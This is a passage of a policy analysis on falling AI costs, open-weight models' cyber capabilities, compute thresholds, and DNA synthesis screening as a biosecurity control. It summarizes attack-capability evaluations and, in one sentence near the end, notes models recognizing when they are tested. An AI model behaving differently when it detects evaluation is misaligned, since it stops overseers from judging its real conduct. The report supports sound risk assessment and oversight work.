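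In the first pair, the cost of the same short task fell about 2.5-fold in four months. This is somewhat faster than a decline of five- to tenfold a year, which would give 1.7- to 2.2-fold over the same period, but roughly consistent with it. The second pair's 45-fold drop is far larger, partly because DeepSeek charges so little. Neither pair shows how much the price of the cheapest adequate model fell, because AISI compared the open models with two of Anthropic's expensive ones. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models on other companies' servers or its own, so its real costs may have differed.

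For the price of one long run on Opus 4.5, a user could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times, at $1.19 per run. But V4-Pro got less far in the network attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time. If V4-Pro always stalls for the same reason, 71 runs are no better than one. Completing the whole attack could therefore cost much more than $1.19, and if V4-Pro never succeeds, no amount of money spent on runs would be enough.

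AISI and CAISI then tested a stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, shortly before its developer was due to publish the parameters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. The model completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. At these rates, a complete attack would take Kimi K3 ten runs on average, and those two closed models fewer than two. In a separate test on 41 browser flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, whereas the best US models did so for about 20.

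A complete run suggests that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it a way in. It doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

In July, AISI would not predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview had made. GLM-5.3, an open model, appears to have largely matched it within a few months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarizes a controlled test by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of a widely used browser for about $1,000 each. Many criminals can afford that, as can most organizations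 that want to test their own software.

### Would a biological capability take as long to spread?

AISI tested only cyber skills and warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". Cyber skills may spread unusually fast, because a developer can train a model on millions of programming problems that a computer can check. Biology has fewer problems that a computer can check, but much biological knowledge is in published papers that any developer can use.

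*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) measures how far open models trail closed ones in overall ability. For each open model's score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the researchers looked up when a closed model first reached it. The average lag since January 2026 was four months, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found the previous October. The difference in ability was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

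*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another index and found that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The developer of a closed model may have longer than that to prepare, because the count starts when the model becomes public, and the developer may have had a model that good for some time before then.

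Other estimates are longer. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The estimates differ partly because of the choice of tests. Developers can train on public test questions, by accident or on purpose. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public tests with eight whose questions are wholly or partly private. Open models trailed by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten on the private ones, and the gap had grown since early 2025.

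CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 fit this pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, the public set of software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The private tests could also exaggerate the lag. To keep the questions secret, evaluators often run open models on third-party servers, which sometimes make the models perform slightly worse. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private tests, which could have inflated its scores. Still, developers of closed models probably have more varied training data and more feedback from paying customers, so the lag in real work may be at least as large as in the private tests.

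These figures don't show how far open models lag in biology. The closest evidence in CAISI's assessment is a pair of public science tests that include biology, on which GLM-5.2 scored four to five percentage points below GPT-5.5. This small gap may mean that open models are close behind in biology generally, or only on public exam questions. A government planning for biological risks would be wise to assume a delay near the short end of the range, since it has more to lose by preparing too late than too early.

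All these figures give the age of a closed model when an open model caught up with it. Nobody can yet measure how long today's best closed models will stay ahead.

### From a rented server to a desktop computer

The largest open models aren't easy to run at home because their parameters take up about a terabyte (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*), far more than a gaming chip can hold in memory. Most people who want to use one have to rent computing or pay a hosting company, which can still check identities and refuse customers. This control is weaker than the original developer's, because many companies can host the same model, and a group that owns a few suitable chips doesn't need a hosting company.

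Small models remove even that barrier. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, since developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. The estimate is also more than a year old, and it measures general ability rather than the ability to carry out the long attacks in AISI's simulation.

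In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to average 35% on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. None of the models scored above 52%, so the trend is weak evidence of how large a model with frontier abilities must be. If the trend did hold for frontier abilities, those that need a one-terabyte model today would need a 100-gigabyte model in a year and a 10-gigabyte model in two, which would fit on a gaming chip.

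### Why limits on training compute weaken

Some laws single out models by how much computing was used to train them. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as a possible systemic risk, and its developer has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The threshold limits these extra duties to a few large developers, which keeps compliance costs low for everyone else, but it doesn't restrict who can use the models. Training compute is a convenient measure because large training runs need a lot of chips and electricity, but Ansari points out that regulators still rely on developers' own figures.

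The main weakness of a computing threshold is that the same amount of computing produces a better model each year. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls 3- to 60-fold a year. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, it would take 10^25 in about two years at the slow rate, or about seven months at the fast rate. A regulator would have to lower the threshold at the same pace to keep covering models with that capability.

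A higher threshold could exclude even leading models. Ansari describes a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 operations, which is below that limit, but labels the figure speculative.

Open-weight models take even less compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5, all released between December 2025 and January 2026, each took between 4.2 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about half the current EU threshold. They would not face the extra duties unless regulators designated them for another reason.

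Lowering the threshold would eventually restrict a lot of ordinary work. Puri estimated the computing needed for several kinds of fraud and disinformation, and for common uses of AI such as transcribing customer service calls and predicting the shapes of proteins. Every legitimate use in the comparison needed more computing than the harmful ones, so a limit low enough to prevent the harmful uses would block the legitimate ones first. The comparison doesn't cover biological weapons, but the same problem would arise for any dangerous capability that a small model could provide.

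Barnett proposes a much stricter system, in which governments would ban training above a set limit, keep large groups of AI chips in monitored data centers and restrict research that makes training more efficient. He wants to act before a dangerous model exists because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Countries also have no reliable way to prove to each other that they have deleted every copy of a model. Rival states would have to agree to such a system, and it would hold back useful research as well as dangerous research.

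Once a dangerous model can be downloaded, limits on training don't affect the people who run it. Current policy does little about this. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House program reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but apparently doesn't cover open ones.

### What open weights are good for

A ban on open-weight models would sacrifice several benefits that AISI lists. A hospital or law firm can run a model without sending private data to another company, adapt it to a specialized job, and rely on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw it. Some safety research is possible only with access to a model's parameters.

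Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of people commercial companies might never have served. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for Māori, and farmers in East Africa use a model on their phones to identify diseases in cassava plants, even without a signal. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, but its examples are hard to dismiss. However, these uses don't require frontier abilities, so a rule that covered only the few most capable models wouldn't affect them.

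Security is a harder case because defenders want the same skills as attackers. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems able to stop one attack could stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

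Both points apply to cyberattacks, where openness helps defenders who can act quickly. The argument for openness is weaker in biology, where even a very capable model may not find a treatment.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Removing documents about hazardous subjects from a model's training data is one safeguard that can still work after someone downloads the model. The model then has much less knowledge of those subjects, rather than having the knowledge and refusing to share it.

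For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats. The filtered models scored much lower on the removed subjects but did as well as the others on unrelated tests. They were also far more resistant to attempts to teach them the missing material than models with safeguards added after training.

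Filtering has limits. These models were small, and a frontier model might be able to work out more of what its developer had removed. Filtering removes specific knowledge but leaves the general ability to reason, so the researchers recommend combining it with other safeguards. It probably works better for biology than for cyber, because attacking software takes many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Removing too much would make a model less useful to honest biologists, and a developer can't take back an unfiltered model it has already published.

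Filtering training data costs little compared with training a large model, and it mostly restricts people who lack the dangerous knowledge, the same people cheap AI would help most. But each developer can filter only the data for its own models. If one company filters its data and another publishes an equally capable model trained on unfiltered data, people looking for the missing knowledge can download the second model.

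## Can controls on DNA orders and laboratories keep pace?

Most biological work requires DNA, equipment and lab space, and the companies that supply these can still refuse a customer, even if the customer has an unrestricted AI model. But as of late 2026, few suppliers are legally required to check. US rules published in November apply only to federally funded research and don't take full effect until October 2027. The EU is still debating a law, and Britain relies on voluntary guidance.

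### Why analysts look to physical inputs

Sytsma sees export controls mainly as a way to gain time, and argues that the inputs that turn an AI capability into harm may stay "scarce and governable" after the models no longer are. Anyone can copy a model's parameters at almost no cost, but someone has to make and deliver every piece of DNA, so the seller can check the order first.

Synthetic DNA costs 7 cents a base pair, which almost anyone can afford, so any protection has to come from sellers who are willing to refuse orders.

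Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call synthesis the key chokepoint because it turns a sequence on a computer into genetic material. They write that after an evaluation of more than 200 other physical chokepoints, the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio decided to put more effort into screening DNA orders.

### How a company screens an order

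In synthesis screening, a company that makes synthetic DNA checks each order and customer before filling the order. Software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and the company verifies the customer's identity. If the software finds a match, an employee with biological training reviews the order and asks what the customer wants it for. The company can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the authorities. The DNA maker GENEWIZ, for example, states in *Gene Synthesis Services* that it screens sequences and customers and evaluates any match before going ahead.

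People who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need DNA from dangerous organisms, so an order that matches it is usually not evidence of bad intent. The company therefore has to judge the customer as well as the sequence.

Deciding what belongs in the database is also hard. A 2010 National Academies study found it impossible to predict from a sequence alone whether it could cause disease, as recounted in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Early US guidance avoided the problem by using existing lists of regulated organisms. Later versions tried to identify the genes that make an organism harmful, wherever they occur. A longer list catches more dangerous sequences but also produces more false alarms to investigate.

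Researchers have tested screening software with AI-designed sequences, some of which it missed, and developers then updated it.

Screening in practice has been uneven. In a 2024 audit by Edison, Toner and Esvelt, 36 of 38 companies agreed to supply orders that the auditors thought they should have stopped. The industry's consortium called the study misleading and said its members had screened the orders and the customers correctly. Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies in the same period and attributed the variation in their screening methods to the lack of standardized oversight.

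### From a voluntary protocol to a condition of funding

Companies began screening DNA orders before any government asked them to. After scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, some sellers worried about both misuse and clumsy regulation. In December 2006, a US advisory board recommended common screening standards and suggested requiring federally funded researchers to buy from sellers that followed them. The government took more than 17 years to adopt that requirement.

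| Date | Measure | Force |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Five companies form the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and announce a shared protocol | Voluntary, for members |
| October 2010 | US health department issues guidance for sellers of double-stranded DNA | Voluntary |
| October 2023 | Revised US guidance adds RNA, single-stranded DNA, resellers, users and makers of synthesis machines | Voluntary |
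| April 2024 | White House framework tells federally funded researchers to buy only from sellers that screen | Condition of funding, due to start in April 2025 |
| October 2024 | UK issues guidance for sellers and users | Voluntary |
| May 2025 | US executive order calls for a new framework within 90 days | Halts the 2024 framework |
| December 2025 | European Commission proposes the Biotech Act | Proposal |
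| January 2026 | Senators introduce a bill covering all US sales | Proposal |
| November 2026 | White House issues a new screening policy | Condition of funding, in full force in October 2027 |

The 2010 guidance on screening DNA orders was the first from any national government, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. A 2015 review found that most companies followed it voluntarily. The 2024 framework would have required funded researchers to buy from companies that screen orders, but it let those companies attest to their own compliance. The executive order of May 5, 2025 came nine days after the framework's start date. Epstein and colleagues found that researchers were unsure which rules, if any, still applied.

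The replacement for the 2024 framework arrived 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements. Anyone who receives federal life science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, use screening software that the standards agency NIST has tested, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The 2024 framework had no penalties or outside testing.

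The policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A later president could also withdraw the policy, as happened to its predecessor. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would put screening into law.

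DNA sellers already have some legal duties, although no general law requires them to screen orders. US rules on dangerous pathogens and exports restrict who may receive certain sequences, and a company can face penalties for supplying them to the wrong customer. In 2004, Congress also made it a crime to synthesize the smallpox virus without authorization, punishable by 25 years to life in prison.

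The EU's proposal would go further than the US policy by binding every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU. Sellers would face audits by national authorities and fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the regulation in 2027. EU health ministers held only a first debate on it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

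Under the UK guidance, sellers should verify every customer's identity and have customers update their details every 18 months. Mehta and Hopkins still list the guidance as voluntary in their October 2026 comparison.

### The same check on a cheaper product

Running screening software on one more order costs very little, but investigating a flagged sequence takes an expert's time, which doesn't get cheaper when DNA does. When the US government asked for comments in 2020, respondents complained that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making short pieces of DNA.

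Suppose that software and routine checks cost $2 per gene, and that one gene in fifty needs a $150 review, which adds an average of $3 per gene. The table applies this hypothetical total of $5 to a gene of 1,000 base pairs. The table's first two prices come from Carlson's surveys, and the third comes from Twist's current list price.

| Date | Price of the gene | Screening as a share of the price |
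|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $780 | 0.6% |
| 2014 | $300 | 1.7% |
| 2026 | $70 | 7.1% |
| After another tenfold fall | $7 | 71% |

A firm that skips the check can use the saving to win customers. Suppose the $70 gene costs $62 to make and deliver, or $67 with screening. A firm that screens earns $3. A rival that doesn't screen can charge $66 and earn $4, while the first firm would lose $1 on every gene at that price. The customer gets the same DNA either way, and the benefit of screening goes mostly to people outside the sale.

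Sellers have their own reasons to screen. They could be liable for what a customer does, and Epstein and colleagues write that the whole industry knows a disaster involving synthetic DNA would hurt its sales. But such a disaster would hurt the firms that had screened as well as the one that hadn't, so each firm has a stake in whether its competitors screen.

The industry had this argument in 2009, in a dispute *Nature* called a "standards war". A group of German firms was finishing a code that required human experts to examine doubtful orders. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic comparison with a preselected list that would be kept current. Their method was faster and cheaper but less thorough. Critics objected that many firms already did better, and the two companies dropped the idea within months. That November they helped found the IGSC, whose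 protocol included expert review. So competition doesn't always lower standards, although a gene cost about ten times as much in 2009 as it does now.

Twist's list price for its simplest genes has not changed since 2020, so the pressure may have stopped growing for those products, at least for now.

The $5 average leaves out the first check of a new customer, which can matter more. Twist shipped about 139 genes per customer in its latest reported quarter. Spread over that many genes, a $50 customer check would add 36 cents to each, but it would add 71% to the price of a single $70 gene. The burden is therefore heaviest for students, start-ups and community laboratories. A seller might find it cheaper to turn them away than to find out who they are, even though unknown customers are the ones it has most reason to check.

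### Who should pay for screening?

One remedy is to give DNA sellers free screening tools. SecureDNA, which began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, offers free software that compares orders with its database while both are encrypted. This keeps customers' designs private and prevents anyone from reading the database as a list of dangerous sequences. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization launched in 2024, also provides a free, open-source screening tool.

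Companies that use free software still have to pay reviewers. In the example, free software would save part of the $2, while a tool that halved the number of flagged orders would save $1.50 on reviews. A common list of dangerous sequences could also help, since each company would no longer have to make its own. Respondents in 2020 called an annotated government database one of the best ways to cut costs, and the new US policy makes NIST responsible for maintaining a list.

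Purchase rules instead make some of a seller's income depend on compliance. US buyers account for about 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, so a foreign company that wants their business has to meet US conditions. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That seems optimistic for the present policy, which covers only buyers with federal money, because the estimate includes the whole US market.

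A seller with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone for simplicity, but NTI points out that nothing requires it. Screening costs $5 an order, which gives the seller some reason not to do it. A seller with only private customers gains nothing from certification. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues for applying the rule to entire institutions and to all federal research funding connected with synthesis. It also calls on Congress to write the rule into law, since companies may hesitate to invest in screening that the next administration could make unnecessary.

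If the law required all sellers to screen orders, the rival in the example would have to spend the $5 too and would lose its price advantage. That helps explain why many manufacturers want regulation. Twist and Ginkgo have endorsed screening bills, and FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists leaders of American DNA makers among the signatories of an open letter in June, alongside the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. The AI companies also have an interest in regulation, since strong checks on DNA orders would make preventing misuse depend somewhat less on their own models.

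Large manufacturers may also like regulation because they can afford it more easily. If a screening department costs $200,000 a year, it adds 20 cents per gene for a firm that sells a million genes a year and $20 per gene for a firm that sells 10,000. Small firms could buy screening from a specialist instead. Mehta and Hopkins want governments to encourage that market, partly so that the rules don't protect the biggest sellers from competition.

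Even supporters of screening don't expect every seller to comply soon. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, with DNA still cheap and easy for legitimate buyers to get. They also want public information to leave a malicious buyer unsure which companies are lax. That will take care, because researchers need to know which suppliers are certified and legislators need to know whether the system works.

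### Machines that make DNA in the user's laboratory

A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the buyer's laboratory. The manufacturer can check the customer at the sale, but it doesn't automatically see what the machine makes afterward. Policymakers therefore have to choose between trusting the owner and requiring checks on each job.

The 2023 US guidance asked manufacturers of DNA synthesizers to sell only to customers with a legitimate use, build screening into the machines and keep track of how owners used them. Commenters on the draft had pointed out that tracking use would mean following a machine throughout its life, including after resale, and that the draft didn't explain how to do this.

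The 2026 policy is stricter. A new machine must refuse any job that verified screening software hasn't authorized, and it may work offline only under conditions that NIST has approved. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks for machines already in laboratories but doesn't require them to, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*.

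The requirement makes honest owners depend on an outside service every time they make DNA, though they may have bought the machine to avoid waiting for deliveries or to keep their designs confidential. Encrypted screening reduces the loss of confidentiality but can't help much when the service is down, so the rules for offline use will matter a good deal to laboratories with unreliable connections. The EU proposal and the Senate bill would also cover these machines, whoever owns them.

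### Laboratories that work for customers

Contract research organizations and cloud laboratories both carry out experiments for clients. If a laboratory buys DNA for a client, the DNA company sees only the laboratory's name unless the laboratory identifies the client. The 2024 framework addressed this by counting both as providers, along with the shared facilities that serve researchers within a university. They would all have had to verify customers and screen orders as DNA companies do.

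A laboratory can absorb the cost of a customer check more easily than a DNA seller can. The hypothetical $50 check, which was 71% of the price of one gene, would be 1% of a $5,000 contract. Laboratory staff also learn more about the work than a DNA seller does, because they receive the instructions and see the results. But they have no agreed list of suspicious experiments to compare a request with, so much depends on their judgment. Automation could weaken that safeguard if nobody at the laboratory still understood what a client was trying to do.

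Laboratories must also follow rules about their own research. US institutions that follow the National Institutes of Health's guidelines on engineered DNA have committees that review experiments, and federal law controls who may possess the most dangerous pathogens. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a US policy from July that treats some research as too risky to pursue and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk work. This oversight depends on institutions cooperating. Mehta and Hopkins mention an illegal laboratory that federal agents discovered near Las Vegas. The people running it would not have submitted their work to a review committee, though they would still have needed suppliers.

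### Is screening worth the trouble?

Epstein and colleagues describe a school of thought that regards screening requirements as "largely performative" because research institutions already supervise the people who use synthetic DNA. This fairly describes most customers, but the argument is weaker for the few who work outside institutions. Cheap AI advice would also help those few more than it would help a supervised scientist.

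The new US policy will create more work. According to 王, Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes it but expects a huge extra load for institutions' biosafety officers. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he worries that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time without assured funding. NTI notes that the policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. If testing falls behind, there may be too few certified suppliers when the purchase rule takes effect, and researchers will wait longer or pay more for DNA. The penalties for institutions could also make universities more cautious than policymakers intend.

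Uneven coverage across countries is another weak point. China has no national screening guidance, although BGI and other large Chinese manufacturers belong to the IGSC and say they screen. New Zealand's bill has stalled in a dispute over genetically modified organisms. An international standard from 2024 gives companies in different countries a common document covering both sequence screening and customer identity, but adoption is voluntary. Access to the US market can persuade exporters to screen, but companies that sell only in their own country don't have that incentive.

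The last objection is that screening can't stop harm that doesn't involve ordered DNA. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Ricin, the most common agent in the historical record, doesn't require altered DNA. Screening also does nothing about cyberattacks or most chemical weapons. It addresses one route to biological harm, but AI design tools could make that route more useful to an attacker. Gronvall supports screening as a partial safeguard and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against an outbreak however it began.

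## Will controls be ready before costly capabilities become cheap?

If AI costs keep falling five- to tenfold a year, a capability that costs $50,000 when it first appears will cost $500 two to three years later. The newest US policy on DNA screening will take full effect 29 months after the executive order that called for it. A government that starts work on controls only when a dangerous capability appears may therefore finish at about the time small groups can afford it, or later.

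### How long before a small budget is enough?

Suppose a capability first appears at cost C, and its cost falls by a factor f each year. After t years it costs C / f^t. An actor with a budget b can afford it once the cost has fallen to b, which takes

t = ln(C/b) / ln(f) years

where ln is the natural logarithm. C should be the cost per success, not the cost of one attempt. The table gives the time until the cost reaches $500.

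| Yearly fall in cost | Starting from $5,000 | Starting from $50,000 | Starting from $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 3.4-fold | 1.9 years | 3.8 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.7-fold | 4.3 years | 8.7 years | 17.4 years |

The central range for the fall in the cost of fixed AI tasks is five- to tenfold, and 3.4-fold is one of the lowest recent estimates. The rate in the last row is close to the long-run rate for transistors and DNA sequencing.

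When costs fall this fast, an actor's budget has less effect on when they can afford a capability. Someone with $5,000 can afford the $50,000 capability one year before someone with $500 if costs fall tenfold a year, but more than four years before if they fall 1.7-fold. If the fast rates continue, a planner who can only guess at attackers' budgets can still estimate to within a year or two when they will be able to afford it.

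The declines in cost may not continue. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a conservative estimate that the computing cost of a fixed workload falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. But the trend has been measured over only two or three years, and earlier technologies often departed from their trends in less than ten.

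A plateau can delay the date a capability becomes cheap more than a modest error in the estimated rate of decline. Suppose the cost of the $50,000 capability falls tenfold in the first year, and then falls about 1.5-fold a year because only cheaper chips are reducing it. It would reach $500 after 6.7 years, rather than the two years it would take if the tenfold decline continued. If a model needs some minimum size to do the work at all, as Epoch AI thinks is likely for general agents, the cost might level off above $500.

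The formula gives only the date when an actor can pay. If every developer with a good enough model refuses to help, the actor has to wait for an open-weight equivalent, so access begins on whichever date comes later. Open-weight models are currently three to ten months behind, which is less than the two or three years in the $50,000 example, so price would usually determine when access begins. GLM-5.3's attacks on a web browser cost about $1,000 each, so the model's release mattered more than the price. If developers kept hazardous biology out of their training data, an open-weight equivalent might arrive long after the actor could afford the task.

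An actor can afford some capabilities on the day they appear. In these cases C is smaller than b, and the formula gives a negative number. Advice at the laboratory bench is already this cheap, since the heaviest AI user in the Active Site trial used at most about $70 worth of tokens. Safeguards for such capabilities have to be ready at release, because there is no initial period of high prices to delay access.

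### How long does a control take?

Developers can put controls in place fastest. In its lessons from running the Active Site trial, METR (2026) writes that recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of software engineers months to build. It advises developers to build filters before a trial shows they are needed, partly because early use reveals how often they block honest scientists.

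Governments can also act quickly when they already have the legal power. On June 12, 2026, the US used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The suspension worked because Anthropic runs the models on servers it controls.

New rules take much longer to take effect. In the 29 months between the executive order on DNA screening and the policy's full force, the cost of a fixed AI task would fall about 50-fold at the slow end of the central range and about 260-fold at the fast end. NTI notes that the policy calls for a review at least every four years. In four years, the cost would fall 625-fold at the slow rate and 10,000-fold at the fast rate.

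A short delay could make a general screening law come too late. Suppose a capability that makes screening more important appeared in December 2026 at $50,000. Its cost would fall to $500 by December 2028 at the tenfold rate, or by October 2029 at the fivefold rate. NTI wants Congress to pass a law early in its next term, which begins in January 2027, with binding rules within a year of enactment and reviews every two years. If Congress passed the law in March 2027, the rules would be due by March 2028, nine months before the earlier $500 date. If they came 15 months late, as the current policy did, they would arrive in June 2029, in time only if the cost fell at the fivefold rate. Mehta and Hopkins list congressional gridlock among the obstacles, so passage by March 2027 is an optimistic assumption.

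The biosecurity field's own schedule is slower. Monrad and colleagues want 90% of DNA providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030, in addition to their target for how many companies screen by then. If costs fall fivefold a year, a task that costs $50,000 at the start of 2027 would cost $400 three years later.

AI experts also expect restrictions on models to take years. The institute surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 on when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Forecasters who expected a late date argued that companies' voluntary restraint replaces government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it.

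These comparisons are somewhat unfair to governments, because work on a control can begin before the capability appears. The large DNA suppliers began screening orders before any AI model could help with biology. A government can also prepare controls during the years when a capability is still too expensive for most people, but only if someone identifies the capability that early.

### Paying more today to see what will be cheap later

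*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) proposes running expensive tests today, which can reveal what many people will be able to do cheaply in a few years. This is possible because reasoning models do better when more is spent on inference, and the cost of any given result then falls. Cottier estimates that thorough and timely testing would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

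Evaluators can also use the time-to-reach formula to work out how far ahead such a test applies. If attackers can spend $500 per attempt, a test with the same budget measures the present danger, while a test at $50,000 per attempt previews what attackers could do for $500 in two to three years. Testing a model on 100 tasks with five attempts each would cost $250,000 at the lower budget and $25 million at the higher one. An evaluator could save money by running every task at the lower budget and using the higher one only for a few of the most dangerous tasks that the model nearly completed.

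This preview probably misses some dangers, because newer models learn to do things that older models could not do with any amount of inference. Even if an expensive attempt fails today, a cheap success could still come soon. An expensive attempt that succeeds is more informative, since it shows that the capability exists and that its price can start to fall.

Evaluators have already underestimated models by testing them with small token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates rise with token budgets, so evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. AISI worked on this with the security company Irregular, which had seen success rates on its own hard tasks rise from near zero to roughly 60% as models improved.

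The cost of a task also depends on the software around the model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a $22,000 comparison in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between agent setups. If an evaluator used the most expensive setup and an attacker later found the cheapest, the evaluator's estimate of when the capability becomes affordable would be about 1.5 years too late with costs falling tenfold a year, and more than two years too late with costs falling fivefold a year.

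Testing is getting more expensive because evaluators have to study the best models, which now cost more to run. Hugging Face cites a public ranking of agents that cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or less than $2 a run. One pass through a test of general assistants can cost $2,829 on a frontier model. Universities and small nonprofits can afford an occasional bill of that size, but not one of $25 million.

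Laboratory trials usually cost more than automated tests. METR puts the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology troubleshooting test that many developers use and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another AI model is fairly cheap. Staff are harder to find than money. Four people worked on the trial for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

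METR proposes two such trials a year, whose results would show how far to trust the quick tests that developers run before each release. Two trials would cost $3.8 million at the first one's price. This schedule suits a closed model, because the developer can tighten its safeguards if a trial finds a problem six months after release. It works badly for an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are public.

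AI companies could pay for this work together, or government institutes could run the trials. Companies have the money and see new models first, but they have a reason to prefer reassuring results. An independent institute would still need their cooperation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that safety testing depends on companies volunteering to work with outsiders. When a model recognizes a test, evaluators also struggle to judge how it would behave elsewhere. A larger budget would not solve that problem, so governments can't rely on spending alone for early warning.

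### What do forecasters think is at stake?

Test results don't show how likely a disaster is, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. The largest early study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how various AI capabilities would change that chance.

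The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The extra 1.2 percentage points amount to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, which is why such a small probability can justify expensive precautions.

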